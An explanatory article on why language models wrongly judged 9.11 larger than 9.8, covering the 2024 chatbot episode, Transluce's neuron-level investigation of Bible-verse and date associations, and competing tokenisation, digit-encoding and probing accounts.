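# How irrelevant learned associations disturb number comparison and arithmetic in language models

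## The 9.11 error and what is needed to follow the dispute

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the summer of 2024, several of the strongest models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. The right answer is 9.9, which equals 9.90. Many models made the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. The error attracted notice because the same models could solve much harder mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about its cause. In October 2024, the research group Transluce traced the error in one model partly to neurons that respond to Bible verses and dates. Other researchers blame how models store numbers, crude rules of comparison, or the layout of the prompt (the text a user gives the model).

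### The episode of July 2024

The question arose from the Chinese television singing competition *Singer*. On 13 July 2024, the show ranked the pop star Sun Nan, who had 13.8% of the vote, just ahead of the American singer Chanté Moore, who had 13.11%. Some viewers protested that Moore had the higher share, and 8% of the 5,191 people who answered one online poll agreed, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*. Other viewers asked chatbots. The Chinese news outlet Yicai then asked 12 leading models whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Eight chose 9.11, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The four that answered correctly were Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen), Baidu's Ernie, Tencent's Yuanbao and a model from MiniMax.

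Two US-based researchers, Bill Yuchen Lin, then at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, then a prompt engineer at Scale AI, spread the example further in posts on the platform X.

The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all answered 9.11. On 25 July the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the example in a post that introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe systems that solve complex problems but fail at very simple ones. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the post in a *Phrase* note on the term's history.

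The published lists of passes and failures differ slightly. Doubao failed Yicai's test, but The Star reported that it answered correctly at once, using the example of US$9.90 and US$9.11. When Sixth Tone asked ChatGPT about 13.11 and 13.8, the answers looked random and came with different reasons. A single reply is therefore weak evidence about a model. A pass also does not always reflect the model's own handling of numbers, since Qwen got its answer by running a short Python program.

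ChatGPT and Kimi also switched to the right answer once users added "in terms of numerical value" to the question, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. That could mean that the models had at first taken 9.11 for something other than a decimal. But most of the models in Yicai's test corrected themselves when reporters merely challenged them, so the added phrase may have helped partly by hinting that something was wrong.

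### Four ways to read 9.11

9.8 is larger than 9.11 only when the full stop is a decimal point. Zhu Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, points out that 9.11 correctly comes after 9.9 in software versions, numbered book sections and Bible verses. The same is true of dates, whether the day or the month is written first.

| Convention | 9.8 | 9.11 | Greater or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | 9.80 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
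| Software version | release 8 of version 9 | release 11 of version 9 | 9.11 |
| Date | 8 September, or 9 August | 11 September, or 9 November | 9.11 |
| Chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 8 | chapter 9, verse 11 | 9.11 |

The conventions differ in how they treat the digits after the point. Each item has the form *a.b*, where *b* has *n* digits. As a decimal, its value is *a* + *b*/10ⁿ, so 9.8 is larger than 9.11 because 8/10 is larger than 11/100. Under the other three conventions, a reader compares *a* first and, if those are equal, compares *b* as a whole number. Since 11 is larger than 8, 9.11 comes after 9.8.

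The two procedures often agree. Both rank 9.45 above 9.3, and they always agree when the decimals have the same number of digits after the point. Writing 9.8 as 9.80 therefore removes the conflict, because 80 is also greater than 11 as a whole number. This is consistent with Sixth Tone's finding that ChatGPT seemed to do better with 13.80 than with 13.8.

A model might compare 8 with 11 because it treats 9.11 as a Bible verse, or simply because it treats the digits after the point as a separate number, with no biblical association. The wrong answer is the same in both cases and does not reveal the cause, so much of the dispute is about what happens inside the model.

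### From the question to the answer

Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A token may be a word, a word piece, one digit or several digits. "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", while "9.8" becomes "9", "." and "8". The model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model in turn updates these lists. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 32 layers, compares these two numbers.

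Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Without them, the activity at the end of the question would contain no information about 9.8 or 9.11. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token's list of numbers separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has one activation per token, a number that is usually far from zero when the text contains something the neuron responds to.

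During training, which sets a model's internal connections from example text, the model learns associations between pieces of text and concepts, such as between 9.11 and the September 11 attacks. These associations are hard to find inside the network, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns of activity that track a recognisable concept. A feature may be one neuron or a direction across many. To find features, researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent the model's activity using a small number of active features.

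After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token with logit *z* has a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *z*. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the model replies with only a number, both 9.8 and 9.11 begin with the tokens "9" and ".", so the answer depends on whether the third token is "8" or "11".

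The gap between the two logits can be small. Suppose, as an invented example, that "11" has a logit of 12.0 and "8" a logit of 11.5. Between the two, "11" gets about 62% of the probability. If some group of neurons adds 0.8 to the lead of "11", removing their contribution puts "8" ahead by 0.3 and changes the answer. Removing any other influence of similar size might also change it, so a repair that works does not by itself identify the main cause of an error.

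Researchers have several ways to measure such influences:

- Attribution estimates how much a neuron or feature contributed to a chosen output token. A common method multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes. This is an approximation, and it can mislead when the effect of a large change differs from that of a small one.
- Suppression sets chosen neurons or features to zero, or near it, while the model runs. It tests directly whether the answer depends on them.
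- Steering is the wider practice of raising or lowering chosen activity to change the output, and suppression is one kind of it.
- Patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. Sandoval, for example, copied the output of one layer's attention heads from a run that ended in the right answer into a run that otherwise ended in the wrong one.
- A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the size of a number, from the model's activity.

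A model can give a wrong written answer even when a probe finds the right information in its internal activity. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes stayed accurate on longer and larger numbers, while the models' verbal comparisons of numbers in different notations got worse.

Written reasoning can also affect the answer, because each token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. A transcript in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comparing 9.11 and 9.8 step by step. It matched the whole-number parts, then wrote that .11 exceeds .8 because 11 exceeds 8, and answered 9.11. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, compared 8.11 with 8.9, rewrote 0.9 as 0.90 and got the answer right. These are single transcripts on different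 pairs of numbers, but they suggest that written reasoning helps only if the model writes the step that lines up the decimal places.

### How present models answer

Leading models now get the plain question right. In July 2025, Zhu Liang reported on the blog of the testing tool 16x Eval that a group of models all chose 9.9 when asked "which is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11". The same models did worse on "which version is bigger", where the correct answer is 9.11. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but explained it as though the versions were decimals. These models had come to read such numbers as decimals by default, even when the question ruled that out.

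Two undated polls by the AI vendor Opper cover newer models. In *Which number is larger?*, 41 of 48 answers were 9.9, including those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seven wrong answers came mostly from old or small models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral Small appears twice, with one right answer and one wrong. All four models in *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?* answered correctly, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. The polls' results agree with Zhu Liang's, but they recorded little more than one answer per model, which is too few to estimate error rates.

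The models that answered incorrectly gave different reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that 11 is greater than 9. Llama 3.3 70B cited the hundredths place, where 9.11 has a 1 and 9.9 has a 0. GLM 4.7 Flash wrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900, then stated that both have a 1 in the tenths place. Yicai had reported the same variety in 2024. Because models give such different reasons for the same wrong answer, a stated reason is a poor guide to what produced the error.

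By 2026 the question was also famous, and a model's training data may have included both the question and its correction. Less familiar versions make a better test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese-language launch announcement of 7 August, describes GPT-5 as a system that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Users soon found that the fast chat version usually failed one such question, 5.9 = *x* + 5.11, where *x* is 0.79. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported 4 correct answers in 50 attempts for that version. The main GPT-5 model, on its lowest reasoning setting, got 47 of 50, and two smaller GPT-5 models got all 50.

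These were informal tests, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The same user found that the chat version was right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, and about 10% of the time when the same words were split over three. Another user reported that it got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong and 5.90 − 5.11 right, so the extra zero helped in subtraction as well.

United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports two answers to a similar equation, 10.9 = *x* + 10.11. One mode of Microsoft 365 gave −0.21, and another, where GPT-5 wrote and ran code, gave the correct 0.79. One can get −0.21 by treating 10.11 as the larger number, borrowing 1 to subtract the decimals (1.11 − 0.90 = 0.21), and then forgetting the borrowing. In Opper's larger poll, Claude 3 Haiku likewise said 9.11 was larger than 9.9 by 0.21. The mistaken comparison seems to have carried over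 into the arithmetic.

In the university's test, earlier text in the conversation also affected the answer. GPT-5 first solved the equation correctly. GPT-4o then gave the wrong answer, −0.21, and GPT-5 repeated it when the tester switched back.

Researchers still study occasional failures on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best score in December 2026 was 92.4%. This score is for easy questions in general, with no separate rate for decimals.

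### The explanations in dispute

Transluce advanced the association account, in which 9.11 activates concepts such as dates and Bible verses, and this activity pushes the model towards answering that 9.11 is larger. In the digit-string account, models represent a number by its digits or tokens, not by its value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) connects this view with the splitting of 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". In the rough-rule account, the model relies on a shortcut, such as treating a number with more digits as larger, that works for most comparisons but fails on this pair. In the prompt-format account, the layout around the question determines whether the model compares the numbers correctly. Sandoval offers the most direct evidence for this account.

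## The view that learned associations intrude

The best evidence that learned associations cause the error comes from one investigation of one model. In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit lab led by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, released Monitor, which it describes as an interface for observing, understanding and steering a model's internal computations (Transluce, 2024). The lab's write-up, *Monitor* (2024), reports how Transluce used the tool to investigate why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small Meta model that Sandoval later studied, judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8.

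The main difficulty is the number of activations to examine. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, so a twenty-token question produces more than nine million activations. To make these manageable, Monitor describes every neuron in words, ranks the neurons for a particular prompt, and groups the descriptions of the highest-ranked ones.

### Describing every neuron

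*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce obtained the descriptions. The researchers ran the model on a large collection of web text and chatbot conversations and recorded which excerpts activated each neuron most strongly. Activations in this model can be negative or positive, and the two extremes can have different meanings. One neuron activated most negatively on text about places such as Puget Sound and most positively on text that mentioned the east coast. They therefore wrote two descriptions for each neuron, about 917,000 in total.

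A language model read 10 to 20 excerpts, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and proposed a description. It did this 25 times for each end of each neuron. A second model then read each description alongside new excerpts and predicted how active the neuron would be at every token. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Transluce kept the description with the highest score.

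The scores could sharply separate good guesses from bad ones. For one neuron in the last layer, a vague proposal about technical terms and official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. On a sample of 100 neurons, the machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each attempt after seeing its score. Describing the whole model cost about $21,000.

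Because the descriptions covered every neuron, nobody had to decide in advance which concepts might matter for comparing decimals. A researcher choosing concepts in advance would probably have included dates and software versions, but the Bible is a less obvious choice.

### Two ways to rank the neurons

Monitor can rank neurons by activation or by attribution. Ranking by activation shows which neurons respond most strongly to the text. This suggests what the model associates with the text, but a strongly active neuron may have no effect on the answer.

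For attribution, the user picks a token in the model's reply, such as "larger". Monitor then applies the common method of attribution, using the logarithm of the token's probability instead of its logit:

attribution = *a* × ∂(log *p*)/∂*a*

Here *a* is the neuron's activation and *p* is the probability the model gave to the chosen token. The second factor, the rate of change, is called the gradient.

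The invented numbers below show how the two rankings can differ. Suppose that the model gives "larger" a probability of 0.80.

| Invented neuron | Activation | Gradient | Attribution to "larger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| September 11 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Decimal fractions | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Bible verses | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The Bible neuron contributes most to "larger", even though it is the least active and the gravity neuron is the most active. The decimal neuron has a negative attribution because it makes "larger" less likely. Each attribution also predicts the effect of suppressing that neuron. Setting the Bible neuron to zero should lower log *p* by about 0.30, which multiplies the probability of "larger" by *e*⁻⁰·³⁰, or 0.74, and reduces it from 0.80 to about 0.59.

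That prediction assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way down to zero. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates of this kind with the measured effects of changing the activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error on the five attention heads with the largest real effects was about 20% of the full range of effects on two tasks and 53% on a fact-recall task. In the older model GPT-2, the estimates ranked one head 27th when its real effect ranked 7th.

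The estimates may be better for the neurons that Monitor ranks. In other models, Zhang and Wang found that correcting for changes in the gradient reduced the error for neuron activations of this kind by only 2% to 7%, which they took as a sign that such a neuron's effect is nearly linear. But attribution can also miss neurons. If a neuron raises the chosen token's probability by one route and lowers it by another, the two effects can cancel in the estimate, a problem that *AtP* (2024) identifies and partly corrects. A high attribution is therefore a good reason to test a neuron, but neurons with low attributions may still matter.

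Even a short ranked list can contain hundreds of descriptions, so Monitor includes what Transluce calls an AI linter, named after the programs that scan computer code for likely mistakes. It groups similar descriptions and flags groups that seem out of place for the prompt. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which applies Transluce's tools to moral questions, describes how the grouping works. A language model shortens each description, and another model converts it into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists. A standard clustering method then groups descriptions with similar lists, and each group receives a machine-written title. The titles summarise the descriptions, and nobody checks them against the neurons' activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the linter also sometimes fails to show an informative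 group.

### What the rankings showed

When Transluce ranked neurons by activation on the question about 9.8 and 9.11, two unexpected groups stood out. One concerned the September 11 attacks, commonly called 9/11, and the other concerned gravity, because falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. Each number had apparently activated its own well-known association.

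Neither association obviously produces the error. If anything, associating 9.8 with gravity means reading it correctly, as a decimal quantity. And a person who thinks of the September 11 attacks on seeing 9.11 can still easily compare the two numbers.

Transluce then ranked the neurons by their attribution to the word "larger" in the model's answer, which added a group about Bible verses. This group is more interesting than the other two because its neurons appeared to push the model towards the word that expressed its mistake. The order of Bible verses also suggested an explanation for the mistake.

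The choice of "larger" leaves some ambiguity. If a reply begins "9.11 is", then "larger" makes it wrong and "smaller" makes it right. But the probability of "larger" also depends on the other words that could fill the same place, such as "greater" and "bigger". A neuron that shifted probability from "greater" to "larger" would get a positive attribution without affecting the comparison. Attribution to the difference between the logits of "larger" and "smaller" would avoid this problem.

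A reader who commented on the founders' letter reported a similar case. When asked how many *r*s are in "berry", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed groups of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This is a single prompt with no comparison, but here too a short piece of text has a common meaning that is irrelevant to the question, and the model seems to do better when that meaning is suppressed.

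### The chapter-and-verse hypothesis

Transluce proposed that the model partly reads 9.8 and 9.11 as 9:8 and 9:11, or as dates. In either reading 9.11 comes later, so the model would be using order to judge size.

For this to happen, the tokens "9", "." and "11" first have to activate neurons associated with verses or dates. Those neurons then have to carry the fact that item 11 follows item 8, or help other parts of the model compute it. Finally, the model has to turn "later" into "larger". This last step needs explaining, because nobody would say that verse 11 is larger than verse 8. The two ideas may overlap in the model because later items in a numbered list usually have larger numbers.

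The hypothesis explains how a model that knows how decimals work could still get this pair wrong. Knowledge of decimals and knowledge of verses would both be active, and the answer would depend on which had more influence. Small changes to the question could then easily alter the answer, which would fit the 2024 finding that some chatbots answered differently when users added "in terms of numerical value".

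Transluce was surprised by the Bible's role at first but later found it plausible, for two reasons. The Bible, quotations from it and commentaries on it are very common in the text used to train language models. The model also seems to have many neurons related to the Bible, since 3,990 of the roughly 917,000 neuron descriptions (about 0.43%) matched terms related to it.

These facts make the association more believable, but they also make it easier to find by accident. About four descriptions in a random sample of 1,000 would match, so a few Bible neurons near the top of a long list would mean little on their own. They would need to appear there more often than chance would predict, and more often than they do for comparisons that the model gets right. Also, English texts usually separate chapter and verse with a colon, although some styles use a full stop, so "9.11" is not the most typical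 form.

Transluce also thought of its explanation after seeing the group of Bible neurons in the rankings, rather than predicting their involvement and then checking. This is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but people can find a story to connect almost any concept with a wrong answer. If the linter had flagged a group about software versions or numbered laws, the same argument about order would have worked just as well.

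Transluce called its write-up a technical demonstration and warned that it had not run the detailed controls it would expect of a full research report. For the rankings, useful controls would include other pairs of decimals, other wordings of the question, and cases where the same model answered correctly.

### Active, influential, or read as a verse

The explanation combines three claims: the concept of a Bible verse is active in the model, this activity influences the answer, and it does so by making the model read 9.11 as a verse. Someone could accept each claim without accepting the next.

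The rankings give fairly good evidence that the concept is active, because neurons whose descriptions mention the Bible or September 11 responded during the question. The main doubt is whether the descriptions fit what the neurons were doing at that moment. Transluce based the descriptions on each neuron's strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attributions are often active at lower levels, where the description may not apply.

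They also report that users of Monitor found "bible" neurons active on text unrelated to the Bible. This could mean that the model wrongly associates the text with the Bible, as the hypothesis requires. But these neurons might also respond to numbered items in general, and the Bible would then be only the most conspicuous thing they respond to.

Llama's standard chat format begins with a short passage that contains two dates, and Choi and colleagues put this passage before every excerpt they used. A date neuron can therefore be active in a conversation without responding to 9.11. Its activity supports the hypothesis only if it occurs at the number's tokens or at later tokens that draw on them.

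Attribution provides some evidence that the concept influences the answer, but it is only an estimate. Transluce also tested this directly by suppressing the neurons, and reported that the model's accuracy rose.

Later work from the lab makes such influence more credible in general, by showing that a neuron with a sensible description and a high attribution can have a large effect on one model's answers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the same neuron descriptions with a refined form of attribution, which still multiplies activation by a gradient but calculates the gradient on a simplified version of the model in which the effects are linear. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before training to follow instructions, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with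 their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron, whose description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a particularly high attribution. By changing only that neuron's activation, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples.

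The same experiments also show what evidence for the verse reading might look like. For the Dallas question, the researchers found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful, including a small group about Texas. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This change fits the neurons' descriptions and is good evidence that they carried information about Texas.

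A comparison of two numbers cannot provide that sort of evidence as easily, because there are only two likely answers. If suppressing the Bible neurons changes the answer from 9.11 to 9.8, the neurons had been helping the wrong answer. But they might have been representing 9:11 as a verse, comparing 11 with 8 as whole numbers, or favouring the word "larger", and suppressing them would produce the same correction in each case. Transluce's rankings therefore support the claim that Bible-related neurons were active and give reason to think that they influenced the answer, but it remains a guess that the model read 9.11 as a verse.

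## The view that numbers are handled as strings and compared by rough rules

A model can wrongly judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers, since 11 is larger than 8. This error requires no concept of a verse or a date. The explanation is simpler than Transluce's, and it avoids the awkward step from "later" to "larger" because the model compares sizes from the start.

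A model could easily learn this rule because it usually works, for example on most prices, which have two digits after the point. The rule also fits the errors on 13.8 versus 13.11 and 5.9 versus 5.11, where none of the numbers has an association as famous as September 11. These pairs are weaker evidence against the Bible explanation, because 13:11 and 5:11 are possible verses too.

### Which rules give the wrong answer

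In computing, a string is a sequence of characters with no numerical value. Treating numbers as strings, as researchers often say models do, does not by itself explain the error. A program that sorts 9.8 and 9.11 as strings compares them one character at a time, as a dictionary orders words. It puts 9.8 after 9.11 because 8 comes after 1, which happens to match the numerical order.

| Rule | What the model compares | Number it picks |
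|---|---|---|
| Decimal value | 0.80 and 0.11 | 9.8 |
| Dictionary order | 8 and 1 | 9.8 |
| Last token, if "11" is one token | 8 and 11 | 9.11 |
| Last token, if each digit is a token | 8 and 1 | 9.8 |
| Digits after the point as a whole number | 8 and 11 | 9.11 |
| More digits means larger | two digits and three | 9.11 |

String handling is therefore too general to explain the error. Either the model reads the 11 in 9.11 as a whole number, or it treats the extra digit as a sign that the number is larger. The two rules give the same answer for this pair but would differ on 9.8 and 9.05.

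### Tokenisation

*Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, attributes comparison errors to the way models split numbers into tokens. Many models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the neighbouring symbols that most often occur together in sample text, regardless of place value. In the survey's example, 12345 may be a single token while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". According to the survey, the model compares the last tokens of 9.11 and 9.9, which are often "11" and "9", and wrongly ranks 9.11 as larger.

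This is an inference from how tokenisers work, and the survey reports no experiment that isolates the effect. The argument also assumes that the model has learned which whole numbers are larger, because tokens are arbitrary labels with no built-in order and the model could not otherwise rank "11" above "9". The model would then be applying correct knowledge of whole numbers in the wrong place.

The survey favours more regular tokenisers, such as Llama 3's, which groups digits in threes. However, Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, note that Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Its tokeniser avoids splitting 12345 and 12346 inconsistently, but the "11" in 9.11 is still a single token. That fits the survey's explanation, since Transluce found the error in a Llama 3.1 model.

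Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a harder case for the tokenisation explanation. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), who studied this model in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, report that its tokeniser splits numbers digit by digit. The model therefore receives 9.11 as "9", ".", "1", "1" and 9.8 as "9", ".", "8", with no token for 11. Yet in the transcript from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, it reasons that .11 exceeds .8 because 11 exceeds 8, which looks like the tokenisation error.

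If the model had compared either the last tokens or the first tokens after the point, it would have compared 1 with 8 and answered correctly. Instead, it must have combined two separate digits into the number 11, as it does whenever it reads the whole number 11. The transcript supports the view that the model treats the digits after the point as a whole number, but tokenisation cannot have joined them. Tokenisation may make the mistake easier in models with a token for 11, but the mistake does not depend on it.

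A single transcript is limited evidence, but this reason deserves more weight than one given afterwards, because the model wrote it before its answer.

The survey also compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic number tasks. Claude compared decimals with at least 90% accuracy up to much greater lengths than the other two did, while Gemini was best at counting digits. The survey attributes such differences to the tokenisers. But the models also differ in training data, size and design, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in their tokenisers.

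### How models encode digits

A model that receives 11 as a single token may still represent the two digits separately internally. Levy and Geva looked for signs of this in models' mistakes. If a model represents a number by its overall size, with some imprecision, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, it might answer 831 or 834. If it represents each digit separately, it is more likely to answer 823 or 633, where one digit is wrong.

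Llama 3 8B was tested on 5,000 sums, each with seven numbers and a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

The same model compared pairs of whole numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. The pairs with different hundreds were therefore slightly harder than the others, although they should have been the easiest if the model had been comparing overall sizes, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

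Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit from the model's activity. Each probe places the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The digit *t* has the position

(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

and the angle of the probe's output shows which digit it has found. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 whole numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average, from the third layer onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they tried other number bases, the accuracy was usually below 20%. A single circle for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

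Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so its result is less surprising. Llama receives each number below 1,000 as a single token, yet it also learned to represent the digits separately. Qwen can do the reverse and combine digits into a number. Token boundaries therefore seem to limit models less than the survey's explanation suggests.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should change the digit by 5, so moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units, and in 10% for the tens. In about half of cases, its answer was within roughly one step of the intended digit. A similar change that assumed that the model arranges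 numbers by size along a straight line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

The circular encoding clearly has some effect, but most attempts to change it did not give the exact result. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in other forms, or that some information may have passed to other parts of the model before they changed the encoding. They tested only whole numbers and left fractions for later work.

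Comparing numbers digit by digit does not by itself explain why 9.11 would seem larger than 9.8. A model that compared the digits after the decimal point from left to right would compare 8 with 1 and get the right answer. To make the mistake, it has to line the digits up from the right, as people do with whole numbers, so that 11 has a 1 in the tens place and 8 has nothing there. Levy and Geva's results make it plausible that models compare digits, but do not show why a model would line them up incorrectly.

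### Number and string at once

The same digits can be a quantity in one text and a label in another. For example, 911 can be a number of people or the American emergency telephone number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether models distinguish these uses. The researchers asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

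They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. Numerical distance depends on the ratio of the two numbers:

*d* = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

Apart from a tiny adjustment that allows for zero, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The researchers converted both distances into similarities and fitted the equation

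rating = α + β × (string similarity) + γ × (numerical similarity)

They repeated the experiment with each number inside int() or str(), the Python commands that turn a value into a whole number or a string. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
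| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Edit distance and numerical distance are correlated, because numbers with similar digits are often close in value, so a better measure of string influence is how much edit distance adds to numerical distance. This is about 0.12 for plain numbers, 0.08 with int() and 0.21 with str(). Stating the type shifted the ratings in the expected direction, but some string influence remained even when the prompt specified whole numbers.

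Asking a model to rate "similarity" is ambiguous, since 200 and 100 do look alike. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also gave the models a practical choice with a clear right answer. In one example, a user needs a compound at a concentration of about 785 parts per million (ppm), and the only test tubes contain 685 and 791 ppm.

| Available tube | Difference from 785 | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
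|---|---|---|---|
| 685 ppm | 100 | 1 − 685/785 = 0.127 | 1 |
| 791 ppm | 6 | 1 − 785/791 = 0.008 | 2 |

The right choice is 791, which is 6 away. A model that matches digits will choose 685, because only its first digit differs. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the more similar digits 36.86% of the time. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 11.38% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47.03%, 19.04% and 0.41%.

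The result for Llama-3.1-8B is good evidence for the string view, because this is the model in which Transluce found the Bible neurons. The model made many mistakes on ordinary numbers with no obvious associations, even though the units in the question made it clear that they were quantities. A probe for numerical distance, trained on the model's activity, had a correlation of 0.92 with the real distances, but its output also had a correlation of 0.39 with edit distance.

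The results for GPT-4o fit this view less well. GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube, yet it answered 9.11 in July 2024. The researchers tested an August version, which may have differed slightly, but a general tendency to match digits probably does not explain GPT-4o's error. Edit distance also cannot determine which of two numbers is larger, so a preference for similar digits would not directly lead a model to choose 9.11.

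Marjieh and colleagues suggest that a model may first infer the digits' type from context, then apply that type's operations. For example, if it treated 1 and 2 as strings, it might "add" them to get 12. They did not test whether this causes errors. If it does, the string view comes close to Transluce's, because dates, software versions and Bible verses could also be types with their own ordering rules. The two views would then differ only on whether the model needs the concept of a Bible verse or just a general type for numbered items.

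### When the right value is present but the answer is wrong

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* showed that a model can compare two numbers wrongly even when their sizes can be read from its internal activity. The researchers asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and trained probes to estimate each number's size from that activity. For Mistral-7B, the probes' estimates were typically off by about 2.3% on artificial questions, but by 19% on numbers in scientific papers.

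They also trained probes to identify the larger of the two numbers. In seven small models, these probes were right 94% to 99% of the time. The same models' written answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe was right 95% of the time and the written answers were right 55% of the time.

The probe and the written answer can differ because researchers train a probe on the right answers. It finds whatever pattern in the activity carries them, even if the model's later layers use something else to choose a token. In Llama-2-7B, for example, a probe could read the right comparison from the model's activity with 98% accuracy, but the model's answers depended only on position. When the worked example in the prompt had the larger number second, the model answered every question with the second number. When researchers swapped the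 numbers in the example, it always answered with the first.

Further training on 8,000 of these comparisons raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. This suggests that many of their earlier errors came from an unreliable link between the values they represented and the answers they wrote, although the training may also have improved how they represented the values.

A model may represent the sizes of 9.8 and 9.11 correctly and still answer that 9.11 is larger. Either a rule about whole numbers or an association with Bible verses could override the correct values, so the finding does not favour either explanation. A successful repair might therefore only remove whatever was overriding the correct values, without teaching the model anything new about decimals.

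There are two reasons for caution. The researchers did not change the models' activity while they were answering, so they could not show which information the models used. The failures also involved mixed notation, and the models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. That result is compatible with the 9.11 error because the numbers had between two and nine digits before any decimal point. Few pairs would have had the same whole-number part, so the models would rarely have needed the digits after the point.

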